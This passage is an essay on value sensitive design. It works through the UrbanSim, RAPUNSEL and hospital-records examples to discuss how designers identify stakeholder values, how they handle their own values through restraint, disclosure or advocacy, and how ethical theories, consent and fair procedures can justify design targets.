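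The percentages also don't show why people object. Suppose that several of the 16 patients object because they live with a violent partner who reads their messages. Their objection would be just as serious if only four patients objected, but four is 2% of the sample, too few to meet either threshold. If the hospital surveyed its staff, 8% might strongly object to any log because they look up their neighbours' records. A team that applied the rule mechanically would let those staff veto the log but would not give the four patients the same power. The team needs to hear people's reasons, and to examine the answers of vulnerable groups separately before combining them with everyone else's.

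Removing a whole option may also be unnecessary. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a paper on chatbots, gives a limit on a feature as an example of a dam. The hospital could text only patients who asked for messages, or leave the clinic's name out of the messages, and then ask the objectors whether the revised design was acceptable.

Dams and flows would be much less useful for the disputes that UrbanSim was built to inform, because more than a tenth of a region's residents would probably object strongly to any serious plan for its growth. Removing every such plan would leave the present rules in place, although plenty of people might object strongly to those too. Planners would at least have to list "change nothing" as an option and put it to the same test.

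### Who gets left out

All these methods depend on whom designers ask. Value sensitive design leaves researchers to judge which stakeholders have priority. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) warns that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalized communities.

UrbanSim's choice of partners was open to a milder form of this criticism. An organisation with published policy guides already has staff, money and a settled position, while tenants who move every year may have as much at stake in housing policy but no association to write their page. Friedman and colleagues recognised that they might have to look for partners to fill such gaps and give them more help, although the team could assist only a limited number. The volunteers who judged the three presentations were mostly favourable, but they were mainly educated and middle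 class, and the team wanted later studies to include young people, older people and the underprivileged.

Access to information also affects who can take part. One volunteer recalled an expert who brought his own transport model to public meetings. Nobody else had the model or the skill to use it, so the others were at "a distinct disadvantage". The team tried out a comment tool that needed much less expertise. People could add photographs of their neighbourhood and comment without knowing how to read an indicator. In one trial, a comment about the need to consider the "underclassed" appeared beside pictures of a person asleep on the pavement and of rubbish containers in an alley.

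Employees with little power may have reasons to keep quiet. A hospital cleaner may know that staff leave patient records open on their screens, but may not want to say so in a meeting with the ward manager. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to make participation as free of risk as possible, so the hospital could interview cleaners privately and report what they said without naming them. Patients with severe dementia may not be able to take part at all. Friedman and colleagues recommend that members of the affected group represent their interests where possible, and advocates otherwise. But a daughter who speaks for her father may care more about his safety than he does, so the hospital should record her view as hers.

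### Weighting a community's values

When a project affects a whole community, its designers may want to give each value a numerical weight. Verma, Snyder and colleagues find that it is hard to select and weight a community's values both fairly and transparently. Their paper, *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), is about how the developers of fusion power plants should work with the public. Developers will have to decide how much land and water a plant uses, what waste it produces and how it handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Verma and colleagues want communities to influence these decisions early, because the builders of older nuclear plants largely made such decisions alone and met lasting opposition.

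In the increasingly popular best-worst method, a participant names the most and least important values on a list and then says how much more important one is than another. Suppose an expert thinks safety is twice as important as jobs and six times as important as scenery, which makes jobs three times as important as scenery. The weights are then 60% for safety, 30% for jobs and 10% for scenery. Unlike value dams, weights allow a high enough score on safety and jobs to make up for any amount of damage to the scenery.

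Verma and colleagues note that the method relies on expert opinion, and that researchers sometimes take the values from published literature rather than from the community. Critics worry that the method may overlook or misrepresent what individuals care about. Asking residents directly would help but would not remove the problem. For example, a resident who trusts the safety regulator might give scenery 60%, jobs 30% and safety 10%. Averaging her weights with the expert's gives 35% for safety, 30% for jobs and 35% for scenery, which matches neither person's ranking. A developer who published only the average would hide the disagreement that most needed discussion. Showing how each design performs under both sets of weights would be better, much as UrbanSim let rival organisations interpret the same simulation in their own ways.

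Verma and colleagues also offer a way to work out what a disagreement is about. They cite research that traces opposition to energy projects to local concerns about health, landscape and livelihoods, and to distrust of those who choose the sites. They reject the assumption that people oppose these projects because they do not understand them. They argue that a community and a developer can differ over values, over the norms that state what a value requires in practice, or over the design itself. Suppose both sides value safety, but the developer aims to keep tritium releases within the legal limit and the residents want none at all in the river where they fish. They differ over a norm, and a change to the cooling system might satisfy both. If the residents mainly object to a large industrial building in the valley, that change will not resolve their objection.

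Some of these differences may never be resolved, and Verma and colleagues accept that people may reject certain technologies in any form. Where agreement is possible, it can take years. They cite a Canadian nuclear waste project in which experts and people living near the proposed site spent fourteen years building the understanding that led to the community's consent. They also criticise public engagement on fusion, including their own case studies, because organisers seldom ask developers to state their values and norms. Residents may then spend months explaining what matters to them without learning what the engineers hope to achieve or which compromises they would refuse.

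## Designers' own values: disclosure, restraint and advocacy

Engineers who ask a community about its values usually have their own opinions about the project, and those opinions can affect the design even if nobody asks about them. According to Friedman and Hendry, designer values include both personal beliefs and professional ethical standards. Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2005) define the term more broadly in *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming*. Their definition covers values inherent in team members' beliefs, commitments and economic, cultural and disciplinary backgrounds, so it can include values that designers have never noticed they hold.

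### Convictions, duties and assumptions

An engineer at the imaginary hospital might believe that software built with public money should be open to everyone. This is a personal conviction, so she can argue for it or keep it to herself, and disagreeing with her doesn't make a colleague a worse engineer.

A designer has professional duties as well as personal values. If she discovers that the system sometimes mixes up two patients' allergies, she has to report it, even if her colleagues don't care. Her manager cannot release her from that duty by leaving patient safety off the list of project values. Friedman and colleagues hope that human values will become a criterion for judging systems poor "and designers negligent". A designer may be negligent for ignoring a duty, but not for lacking a particular conviction.

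The same engineer might design the patients' website assuming that everyone has a phone that nobody else uses. She would probably not call this assumption a value, but it favours independent patients over those who rely on a daughter or a carer to read their messages.

A project can reasonably ask the designer to keep her views on open software out of the design, but it should not ask her to suspend her duty to report faults. She cannot declare the assumption about phones until somebody has noticed it.

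### Why designers cannot simply set their values aside

A designer who tried to defer entirely to users would still have to decide which problem to solve, whom to consult and how to interpret the answers.

The game design article that Borning and Friedman assigned to their University of Washington students came from RAPUNSEL, a project to teach middle-school girls to program in Java. Flanagan and colleagues explain that the team attributed the shortage of women in computing at least partly to how schools taught scientific subjects. The team hypothesized that girls might learn programming more easily in a social setting, so it built a multiplayer online game. A team that wanted just as much to help women, but blamed hostile workplaces for the shortage, might have built a service for reporting harassment. Both teams could have consulted girls and women at every stage, but they would have been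 consulting them about different products.

Designers' assumptions also affect whom they consult. Watkins and colleagues, who worked on a phone app for public transport passengers, used a stakeholder analysis to identify bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders. If they had thought of the app only as a service for passengers, they could have interviewed many passengers without learning how it might affect drivers' working day.

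Designers then have to interpret people's answers. Flanagan and colleagues warn that what people say in focus groups does not always match what they do when they test a product. Suppose some girls say they dislike competition, then spend most of a test session trying to beat each other's scores. A designer who already thinks competition drives girls away from computing may give more weight to what the girls said, while one who enjoys competitive games may give more weight to what they did. More testing might help, but the designers would still have to decide which evidence mattered more.

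Friedman and Hendry accept that a technology partly reflects the values of its design team, whether or not the team intends it to. Designers can reduce this influence (restraint), tell people about it (disclosure) or use it deliberately (advocacy), and a team can combine these approaches.

### Restraint

Under a policy of restraint, designers keep their own values out of the product unless the project adopts them. The main example is the UrbanSim team, whose members leaned towards environmental protection but had promised to be even-handed. According to Friedman and colleagues, the team set up periodic design reviews to make sure the project's values received enough attention. Friedman and Hendry also mention a set of principles and a scheme for deciding what to work on next.

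The best argument for restraint is that nobody gave designers their power so that they could promote their own values. A programmer who wants denser cities has one vote in a local election, like her neighbours. But if she builds a simulation for planners and puts the loss of farmland on the first screen and house prices on the fourth, she may influence every meeting where they use it. Residents who disagree with her could argue against a speech she gave, but they may never notice the order of the screens.

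A designer's values can also affect many small decisions that are each easy to defend. The programmer might test the emissions figures more thoroughly because she finds them interesting, explain them more clearly, and colour new suburbs an alarming red. A single review at the start would miss most of these decisions because they come later. Reviewers who meet regularly can look at a few months of work at once and ask whether the decisions all favour the same values.

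Written rules can help a team answer suspicions of bias. An estate agent who knew about the UrbanSim team's sympathies might have distrusted its new environmental indicators. But the team's rule for choosing indicators gave weight to categories that had none and to partners' requests, so the agent could check whether the team followed the rule without having to trust its members' intentions.

However, the team also wrote the rule, and people who cared about the environment might have found a rule about filling empty categories especially attractive when the environmental category was empty. The rule still seems fair, but colleagues who share a leaning are badly placed to judge whether it is. A review is likely to be more useful if it includes someone who would have preferred a different result.

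The main objection to restraint is that designers can only hold back values they know they have. If everyone at the review owns a phone, they may not think to question the assumption that patients do too. Restraint could make this worse, because a team that has promised to be even-handed may start to think it is neutral and stop looking for its biases.

### Disclosure

Designers who cannot remove their values from their work can at least tell people about them. In a 2012 essay, Borning and Michael Muller suggested four changes to value sensitive design, including more room for different positions on values and more context for any list of them. The other two were to make participants' voices stronger and researchers' voices clearer in publications.

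Borning and Muller objected to research reports that attribute every claim to an unidentified "we". Readers cannot tell whether the researchers shared a background with the people they studied, or disagreed with them about the subject. Researchers who paraphrase an interview may also report their own thoughts as the participant's without realising it. Quoting people directly reduces this risk, although the researchers still choose which quotations to print.

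In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues turned the proposal about researchers into practical advice, recommending that a team write a designer stance once it has identified its project values. The stance describes the background and perspectives of the people doing the work. By 2020 this had become a best practice in the field, according to *The future of value sensitive design* (Friedman, Hendry and colleagues, 2020). Researchers now often include a "Researcher Stance" section, which covers their background, their relation to the participants and any personal values that might help readers evaluate the study.

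The survey's example comes from Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, a project built around interviews connected with the United Nations court that tried people for the 1994 genocide. In a 2013 paper, Yoo and colleagues described the team that carried out one part of the project. The team began with researchers at universities in the United States and Canada, including designers, technologists, videographers and scholars of law, human rights and conflict resolution. Several had previously worked in Rwanda or nearby countries. The Rwandan members were counsellors and interpreters experienced in helping people recover from mass violence.

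Yoo and colleagues added that their work was independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations. This could matter a great deal to readers, because participants might hesitate to criticise any of the three in front of its representatives. The researchers also named their Rwandan partner, a Quaker-based organisation whose workshops bring survivors and perpetrators together to rebuild their communities. Readers can infer from this that the participants were probably willing to meet people from the other side. Survivors who would refuse to sit in a room with a perpetrator might want very different things from an archive.

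The statement helps readers judge how far to generalise from the study, but it describes the researchers' jobs and organisations in much more detail than their values. Readers learn that the partner organisation promotes reconciliation, but not whether the researchers thought forgiveness should come before punishment, or whether they disagreed with each other about it. Two teams with the same qualifications but opposite views on that question could have built different archives.

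Disclosure can address influence that restraint cannot remove. It may also help the designers, because someone who has to describe her background may notice that all her colleagues went to similar universities. The main objection is that disclosure leaves the product unchanged and leaves other people to correct for its bias. If UrbanSim's designers had announced their environmental sympathies on every page, a sceptical farmer would have known what to look for, but she would still have needed a way to check the figures. Without one, she could only have trusted the whole system less, including the parts that were accurate.

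A stance published in a research paper reaches mostly other researchers. People at a workshop in Rwanda are unlikely to read the proceedings of a computing conference, and users of a commercial product may have no paper to read. A team that wants to inform the people its work affects has to tell them directly, in their own language, and early enough for them to object.

Disclosure can harm designers too. Suppose an engineer on the hospital project was once a psychiatric patient. Her experience is highly relevant to the privacy of records, but she should not have to publish her medical history to work on them. The team could instead write that some of its members have used mental health services. In a team of three, even that might identify her, so she should be free to leave it out as well.

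### Advocacy

Designers who follow a policy of advocacy treat their own values as a legitimate source of design goals. In *Values at play*, Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2005) observe that many designers struggle to balance their own values with those of users, other stakeholders and the surrounding culture. In the companion paper, *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming*, they say that building values into games can be a form of political or moral activism, because it is a deliberate attempt to bring about change. They describe RAPUNSEL's purpose as an "activist agenda".

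In RAPUNSEL, players write Java code to make their characters perform increasingly complicated dances. To encourage cooperation, the designers let players store code in virtual notebooks and carry it from one part of the game to another. A player earns several points whenever somebody else looks at her code, and many more when somebody borrows and uses it. She also earns points for writing original code.

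The case for advocacy is that designers who only respond to existing demand tend to repeat what people already know. A girl who has never seen a programming game she liked can hardly ask for a better one. Copying an ordinary scoring system would also have influenced her. A game that gives points only for beating other players encourages competition, even if its designers chose that system because everyone else used it.

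But designers can easily assume that people want what the designers think is good for them. Flanagan (2005), in *Troubling ‘Games for Girls’*, calls it a "thorny issue" that such projects tend to group female players together and assume they all share the same preferences. RAPUNSEL's hypothesis about social settings came close to this. A girl who likes solving puzzles alone might have found a game full of sharing and dancing no more appealing than the lessons it was meant to improve on.

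RAPUNSEL had two safeguards against this. The team worked with middle-school girls as "design partners", who advised it and commented on the game throughout development. The designers also added a value of their own, diversity, which emerged while they were building prototypes to explore more technical matters. They gave the game contrasting goals, such as social recognition and competition, to suit different kinds of players, which helped to correct a possible bias in another of their values. The girls' influence was real but limited, because the adults had decided that the game would teach programming before most of the girls were involved.

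The team also had to settle disagreements over whether the characters should be human, and whether their bodies should be sexualised or neutral. Flanagan and colleagues recommend looking first for a design that removes the conflict, which they call "dissolving" it. When that fails, the key parties compromise or agree that one value outweighs the others. This is a useful limit on advocacy, because designers have to defend their values to people who hold different ones. It works less well if the people who would object are absent. Parents, for example, might have had strong views on how a game for their daughters should portray women's bodies.

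### How the two projects classify values

RAPUNSEL and UrbanSim use similar categories for different purposes.

| RAPUNSEL | Nearest category in UrbanSim | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definition values, which appear in the funding proposal or project description | Project values | A project value may also come from other kinds of agreement |
| Designer values | Designer values | UrbanSim keeps these out unless the project adopts them |
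| User values | Stakeholder values | UrbanSim's category includes people who never use the system |
| Collateral values, which emerge as designers choose between specific features | None | UrbanSim's team would have to ask who holds the value and whether to adopt it |

Flanagan and colleagues use the categories to discover relevant values, which they put on a single list that the team then tries to express in the game. Value source analysis keeps a separate list for each category. RAPUNSEL's designers could therefore build their own commitment to diversity straight into the game, while UrbanSim's designers could not do the same with environmental protection.

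A value can also belong to more than one category. Flanagan and two colleagues wrote the proposal that made gender equity one of RAPUNSEL's definition values, and presumably they also believed in it personally. Including it in the proposal made it a public commitment that the funding agency could examine before paying for the work. Diversity was introduced later, in a prototype, without that outside check. It was easy to welcome, but a designer who wanted the characters to dress modestly could have introduced that preference the same way.

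The category of collateral values fills a gap in the UrbanSim scheme. Suppose the hospital's engineers are deciding how soon the system should log out an idle user, and realise that a short limit will force a nurse with arthritis to retype her password forty times a day. Nobody mentioned accessibility in the proposal or the interviews, and the engineers had no strong feelings about it beforehand, but they noticed it because they had to set the limit.

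"User values" is too narrow a category if designers take it literally. Boys, teachers and parents might all have had opinions about RAPUNSEL without playing it. Flanagan and colleagues recommend interviewing and surveying a range of interested parties when a team tests its design, but by then the design may be expensive to change.

The policies suit different settings. RAPUNSEL's designers can promote their own values fairly freely because a girl who dislikes the game can play something else. Designers working on a regional plan have more reason for restraint because a farmer cannot opt out of the plan for her region. RAPUNSEL's designers would also have more reason for restraint if a school made the game a compulsory part of its computing course.

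### A harm that nobody has raised

Suppose the hospital engineer realises that the proposed open data queries could expose patients even after the hospital removes their names. If the hospital has treated only one woman over ninety from a certain village, a neighbour who searches for women of that age from the village will see her diagnosis. No patient has complained, because hardly any of them know how the queries would work.

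The engineer should report the privacy problem as she would any other serious fault. A strict believer in restraint would be wrong to tell her to keep quiet, because patients have already said that they value privacy and she has discovered a fact about how the design would affect it. If the team dismissed the problem because no stakeholder had raised it, it would be using the patients' ignorance to justify harming them.

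Her position is different if she worries that the new system will leave the ward clerks with nothing to do except correct its errors. If nobody has yet mentioned satisfying work as a value, she should propose it for adoption and say that the idea is hers. If her brother is one of the clerks, she should mention that too.

She can also help the clerks form their own opinion. Yoo and colleagues developed a method for this while working with homeless young people, service providers and police officers to design phone tools for safety. At various points they gave participants a prompt, such as a story written by a stakeholder or a card from a pack that designers use to think about values, and asked them to reconsider their designs. A typical instruction is to revise the design "if needed", so participants can decide to change nothing. The engineer could write a short story about a clerk's day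 under the new system and ask the clerks whether it seemed realistic and whether they would mind working that way.

Designers can also show people several designs that each favour a different value. Woelfer and Hendry made three short videos about ways to present paper brochures to homeless young people, one emphasising respect, one autonomy and one trust. If the engineer showed the clerks only her preferred version of their job, they might approve it out of politeness. They would find it easier to disagree if she showed them two or three versions.

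If the clerks understand the change and don't mind it, she should normally drop the matter, since it is their work. She has more reason to persist when the harm would fall on people who cannot be consulted, such as patients not yet born whose inherited conditions might be revealed by their parents' records. Other stakeholders' lack of interest does not show that those people would accept the risk. If the project team still refuses to adopt the value, she can ask them to record her concern and their reasons for refusing, so that a later team can reconsider them.

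### A project value that a designer thinks is wrong

Suppose a programmer on UrbanSim becomes convinced that climate change is so serious that nobody should build an even-handed planning tool. She thinks each fair presentation of a plan for new suburbs makes those suburbs a little more likely to be built.

A designer who thinks she disagrees with a project's commitment to fairness should first check that she does. If the system already reports each plan's emissions accurately, she may only want it to display them more prominently, which she could propose without rejecting fairness. But if she believes the project should favour plans with lower emissions even when most residents prefer something else, she does object to the value and should say so at a design review.

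Friedman and Hendry point out that project values can come from sponsors and clients, so a designer who objects to one may have to take her objection beyond the design team. If the team did not choose the value, it may have no authority to drop it, but it can tell the client why it wants to.

The only option she should rule out is changing the software secretly. That would break a policy of restraint and make any disclosure false. It would not be legitimate advocacy either, because nobody could argue with her or correct her if she was wrong. Even residents who shared her concern about the climate would lose a forecast they could trust.

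A team can also decide that it should not build something. Friedman and Hendry give the example of electronic voting machines that lack a reliable chain of custody (a record of who has controlled the votes). After investigating them, a team might recommend returning to the old mechanical system with paper. One designer cannot make that decision for everyone, but she can raise it as an option, and she should do so before the project has spent most of its money.

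If the programmer loses the argument, she can often stay on the project. Working on UrbanSim does not require her to deceive anyone or to stop campaigning for the climate in her free time, although she should tell her colleagues about the campaign. If she finds that she can no longer write fairly about new suburbs, she could ask to work on something else, such as the speed of the simulation.

She would have a much stronger reason to leave if the project required her to do something wrong herself. Suppose the hospital told its engineers to let insurers read patients' records and to hide this from the patients. An engineer should refuse, whatever the project's official values were, and resign if her managers insisted. But the project would then lose someone who was willing to object, and an engineer with a family to support may not be able to afford to resign. Resigning also would not protect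 the patients, so she might still have a duty to warn them or a regulator afterwards.

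## What justifies making a value a design target

If the hospital openly agreed to let insurers read patients' records, instead of hiding the arrangement, serving insurers would become one of its project values, because a project value must be openly agreed on, whether or not it serves a good cause. Value source analysis would list the insurers' access under the project, privacy under the patients and confidentiality under the engineers. The team could get every entry right and still not know which of these values it should support.

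Philosophers noticed this gap early. According to Jacobs and Huldtgren's *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018), Anders Albrechtslund complained in 2007 that it was unclear which ethical theories and values the approach included. Noëmi Manders-Huits developed a more damaging objection in a 2011 article.

### From "is" to "ought"

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

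1. Interviews and surveys can show a design team what its stakeholders value.
2. The fact that people value something does not by itself show that anyone ought to support it.
3. To justify a design target, a team needs a reason to think that the technology ought to support that value.
4. Value sensitive design commits its practitioners to no ethical theory, and it gives them no other way to get from the facts in (1) to the reason in (3).
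5. Therefore a team that relies on the method alone has not justified its design targets.

Critics call inferring (3) from (1) the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore coined that phrase in 1903 for the slightly different mistake of defining "good" as some natural property such as pleasure. The objection here is closer to David Hume's eighteenth-century point that nobody can deduce what ought to be the case from premises that only describe what is.

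Manders-Huits gives the example of an online system that advises patients with aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in a blood vessel. Patients fill in a questionnaire and receive advice, but they cannot see how the system produced it or what other treatments exist. If a survey found that many of them feared for their autonomy, that would be important, but the designers still would not know whether the patients had understood the system, whether they all meant the same thing by autonomy, or how much autonomy should count against advice that might save their lives.

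Friedman and colleagues accept the second premise, but they added in 2006 that values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings". Manders-Huits thinks this addition reintroduces the fallacy because it turns the study of values into sociology. This criticism seems too harsh. What is valuable can depend on people's interests even if not everything they want is valuable. Pain, for example, matters because of how it feels to the person who has it, and it would still matter if most people said it didn't.

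A design team can also avoid the fallacy by adding a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to cause people serious distress without a good reason. If insurers' access would seriously distress patients, and there is no good reason for it, the hospital ought to keep the insurers out. This argument doesn't deduce an "ought" from an "is", because it starts with a moral claim. Almost everyone accepts that claim, so the hospital can use it without a complete ethical theory. Manders-Huits could answer that a method is needed for harder cases. For example, researchers who want the records to trace a drug's side effects can appeal to a moral premise about preventing harm, and the team then has to choose between the two premises.

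Others would reject the fourth premise because practitioners already screen what stakeholders tell them. According to Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?*, a page from a Dutch research institute, designers should aim at moral acceptability as well as social acceptance, and should therefore scrutinise stakeholders' values. This is a fair description of good practice, but scrutinising values requires a standard to judge them by. What remains of the objection is that the team must state its standard.

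Waiting for attitudes to change would not meet that demand. People's values can shift after a technology arrives, but van de Poel, in *Understanding value change*, treats whether a shift is justified as relatively independent of how it came about. If patients stopped objecting to strangers reading their records, the hospital would still have to ask whether they had found the practice harmless or had given up complaining.

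A team could use at least five standards, and a test case helps to compare them. A chain of pharmacies offers to pay for the hospital's new patient website if it can show patients advertisements based on the clinics they attend. The managers want the money. Hardly any patients know about the offer.

### The moral standing of the value itself

On the simplest view, the hospital should protect privacy because privacy matters morally, regardless of who values it or who pays for the project. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* defends a strong form of this view. It proposes that designers begin by investigating which values are moral, and defines moral values as those that override others. Designers can still consider costs and user satisfaction, but only as factors in a trade-off.

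By that definition, the pharmacies' wish to sell more medicine cannot outweigh patients' privacy. Friedman and colleagues' more cautious rule leaves the weighting to each project, which is sensible because money in a hospital often pays for somebody's treatment. If the pharmacies' payment would keep a dialysis unit open, there are moral reasons on both sides, though the pharmacies' higher sales would still count for very little. The team should therefore ask whom a commercial aim would help, and how much, before dismissing it.

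It is harder to show which values have this special standing. According to Jacobs and Huldtgren, Friedman and colleagues hold, based on evidence from psychology and anthropology, that people everywhere share certain values and that this fact can guide design. In 2003, Friedman and Kahn had allowed that a universal value might take different forms in different cultures. They advised designers to make a system robust enough to uphold the value and adaptable enough for each culture to use in its own way.

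In their 2012 essay, Borning and Muller argued against tying the approach to universal values. They preferred a pluralistic position that let practitioners disagree about whether any values are universal and still use the same methods. Their complaint about the unidentified "we" applies here too, because a few academics in one country who drew up a list of "universal" values would be claiming more authority and impartiality than they had.

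Jacobs and Huldtgren add that even if the evidence were correct, it would show only what people do value, not what they should value. Most societies once accepted the subordination of women, and their agreement did not make it right. People may also use the same word for a value but disagree about what it requires. Manders-Huits observes that people in any culture can endorse human dignity, but that some take it to require equal treatment while others use it to keep women in an inferior position.

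A defender of moral standing can reply that a value may be valid everywhere even if it isn't popular everywhere. The case for medical privacy, for example, can rest on what happens to people who lose it rather than on how many cultures endorse it. An employer might learn of a man's psychiatric treatment and find a pretext to dismiss him. Someone who doubts the value can examine that reason and argue with it. This reply works well for serious and familiar harms but helps less when two moral values conflict.

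On this view, whoever has the best argument decides in theory, but in practice the designers usually decide, or the managers who can overrule them. Patients benefit if those people judge well, but have no say if the judgment is bad.

### An explicit ethical theory

Manders-Huits wanted teams to state their ethical aims and the theory behind them, so that others could see why they made each choice. Jacobs and Huldtgren agree and compare three kinds of theory.

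Top-down theories apply a general principle to every case. A utilitarian, for example, would choose whatever design produces the most welfare. Jacobs and Huldtgren doubt that such abstract principles can settle practical details. Bottom-up reasoning, also called casuistry, compares the new case with cases people have already judged firmly. But any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so the team needs a principle to decide which similarities matter.

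They therefore prefer mid-level theories, which supply a small set of principles for one field of work. In medicine, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use four: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. To apply a principle in practice, people specify when, how, by whom and to whom it applies. The hospital might specify respect for autonomy as a rule that people not involved in a patient's care may use the fact that she attends a clinic only if she has agreed to that particular use and would lose nothing by refusing. The pharmacies' offer breaks this rule, although a version limited to patients who volunteer might not.

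Mid-level principles also suit teams whose members hold different moral theories. A utilitarian may respect autonomy because people usually know what is good for them, and a Kantian because it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means. They can agree on the rule about clinics without settling which theory is right. Jacobs and Huldtgren add that the ethical theory used in design should be simple enough for non-ethicists to apply.

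Jacobs and Huldtgren leave each team to choose its own ethical theory. They suggest Beauchamp and Childress's principlism, the capability approach (which judges arrangements by what people are able to do and be) and a geometric method by the philosopher Martin Peterson. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, notes that they do not advance a particular moral theory and leave a good deal to the designer. A team that wanted the pharmacies' money could look for a theory that allowed it to take the offer. Jacobs and Huldtgren also report the criticism that different people rank and balance the same principles very differently.

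A team can avoid picking whichever theory suits it by announcing its theory before the offer arrives and applying it in every later case. Even a theory chosen for convenience will eventually require something the team would rather not do. Committing to a theory in this way makes the team's choices predictable and lets critics catch inconsistencies, though it does not prove that the theory is true.

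Some recent work looks to virtue ethics, the study of good character and human flourishing. In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill and colleagues argue that designers who rely only on stakeholders' ideas may miss the wisdom of older moral traditions. They looked for existing social media designs that fit the principles of Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society, and documented seven. They then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who thought that, on the whole, the designs embodied the principles. The participants especially liked how the designs encouraged deliberate conversation and personal connection.

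These interviews are useful evidence that a team can turn a moral tradition into recognisable software, but much weaker evidence that the tradition is right, since the approval of 24 technologists only shows what they value. Conwill and colleagues say that designers could use their method with other traditions, including Buddhist and Confucian ones. That makes the method more widely useful, but a hospital with patients of many faiths would still need a reason to choose one tradition.

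The capability approach leads some writers to doubt that a theory should settle which values to design for. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* presents the approach partly as a way to ask whether stakeholders ought to value what they do value. Cenci and Cawthorne, in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, prefer the economist Amartya Sen's version, in which people decide which capabilities are important through public discussion instead of taking them from a philosopher's list.

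A written theory gives the designers a better answer to the pharmacies than "we would rather not", but no control over the budget. Manders-Huits suggested adding a "values advocate" to the team. *Values and Pragmatic Action* (Manders-Huits and Zimmer, 2009) describes two attempts to bring ethics into technical design teams. The difficulties included competing values, uncertainty about the advocate's role and justifying any framework of values. An advocate who can only advise may lose every argument about money, but letting her veto features would give her power over patients that they never granted.

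### The considered agreement of the people it affects

The patients could make the decision themselves. A surgeon may operate on someone who has agreed to it but not on someone who has refused, so agreement can change what is permissible. Stakeholders' views therefore have more authority when stakeholders make the decision than when their views are only survey results. This argument adds the moral premise that people are entitled to decide which risks they take.

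Agreement counts only if people understand the proposal, have heard the arguments against it and can refuse without a penalty. Ticking a box to get a test result does not meet this standard, and neither does a low number of objections, which is all that value dams require. Manders-Huits similarly recommends deliberation over surveys, because people often change their minds once they learn more or have used a technology for a while.

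Even when patients really agree to a design, their agreement may not justify it. Patients who have never had much privacy may not expect any. Poorer patients may accept advertisements because they can't afford to travel to the hospital and need the website. A patient can also only agree for herself. If advertisements for a genetic condition appear on the family computer, a sister who sees them may learn something about her own health that she had chosen not to know.

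The hospital could tighten the conditions by offering the same website without advertisements, checking that people had understood the terms and forbidding any use that revealed facts about relatives. These are improvements, but each rests on a moral judgement that the patients did not make. If the hospital kept adding conditions until only a reasonable proposal could pass, its own idea of what was reasonable would mostly decide which proposals passed, and the patients' agreement would add little.

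Even so, actual agreement can decide matters on which reasonable people differ. Some patients may like to hear about cheaper inhalers, and the hospital has no good reason to stop them. The pharmacies would then have to persuade patients one at a time. Asking each patient gives patients real power over features that each of them can switch on or off. It works badly for features that must be the same for everyone, such as where the hospital stores its records, because one refusal could block any plan. Those who write the question also keep some power, since more patients will say yes to "Would you like health offers chosen for you?" than to "May we tell a pharmacy that you attend the HIV clinic?"

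### A fair public procedure

People who can't all agree on a result may still agree on how to reach one. A resident who loses a vote on a new road can accept the decision as legitimate if she had a fair chance to influence it. UrbanSim's designers needed this kind of acceptance, because people who considered any use of the simulation illegitimate would be unlikely to be persuaded by its results.

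In 2005 Borning and colleagues drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that it is comprehensible, true, sincere and appropriate to the situation, and that a listener can challenge any of these claims. For UrbanSim, this means a farmer should be able to ask what "vacant land" covers, whether the figure is accurate, whether the people who produced it are trying to mislead her, and why a computer model should have a role in the decision at all. If she gets good answers, she has a reason to accept the simulation's use even if she dislikes its forecast.

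In *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, Yetim (2011) argued that the UrbanSim team had borrowed the idea of legitimacy without exploring what it implied for conflicts between values. He found no explicit method in value sensitive design for deciding legitimately who counts as a stakeholder, how to justify a trade-off or which goals to pursue. To fill this gap, he drew on discourse ethics, the moral theory Habermas based on his account of communication.

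Habermas separates values, which concern how to live well, from norms, which concern what people owe each other. He doesn't expect a modern society to agree on values, but he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open argument. Kant had asked each person to consider privately whether everyone could act on a rule, whereas Habermas requires an actual discussion. At the hospital, a very private patient and one who posts her diagnoses online would need to agree only on a rule about advertisers, not on how to live. Yetim recommends that participants also question the boundaries of the discussion, including who was invited and who chose them.

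The pharmacies could take part, but they would need to give reasons that patients could accept. They could point out that the website would open two years late without their money, which is a relevant fact, but not threaten to withdraw it. The procedure therefore allows a sponsor's interests to be discussed without giving them extra weight because the sponsor is rich.

A fair procedure can still produce a bad decision. If cancer patients are the only group that comes to a well-run meeting, the participants might approve advertisements for everyone except cancer patients. Real discussions also have deadlines, technical jargon and confident speakers who talk too much. A deeper difficulty is that the procedure requires equality and openness, so participants can't use it to justify those values.

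Habermas answers the deeper difficulty by arguing that anyone who seriously tries to convince other people already treats them as able to judge reasons, and so cannot consistently deny them an equal hearing. This may work against an opponent who argues, but not against a manager who signs the contract without discussing it. The practical problems need remedies such as a right of appeal, a record of dissent and a date for reconsidering the decision. A body with some public standing, such as the health authority, also has to call the meeting and be willing to follow its outcome. Private companies seldom give anyone outside the firm that much power.

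### Law and human rights

Public bodies have already made some of these decisions. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) proposes that designers of automated systems, for example in hiring, policing and credit, take their main values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union: human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Aizenberg and van den Hoven chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among the member states. A team that adopts it doesn't have to invent a moral theory or rely on whichever stakeholders came to a workshop.

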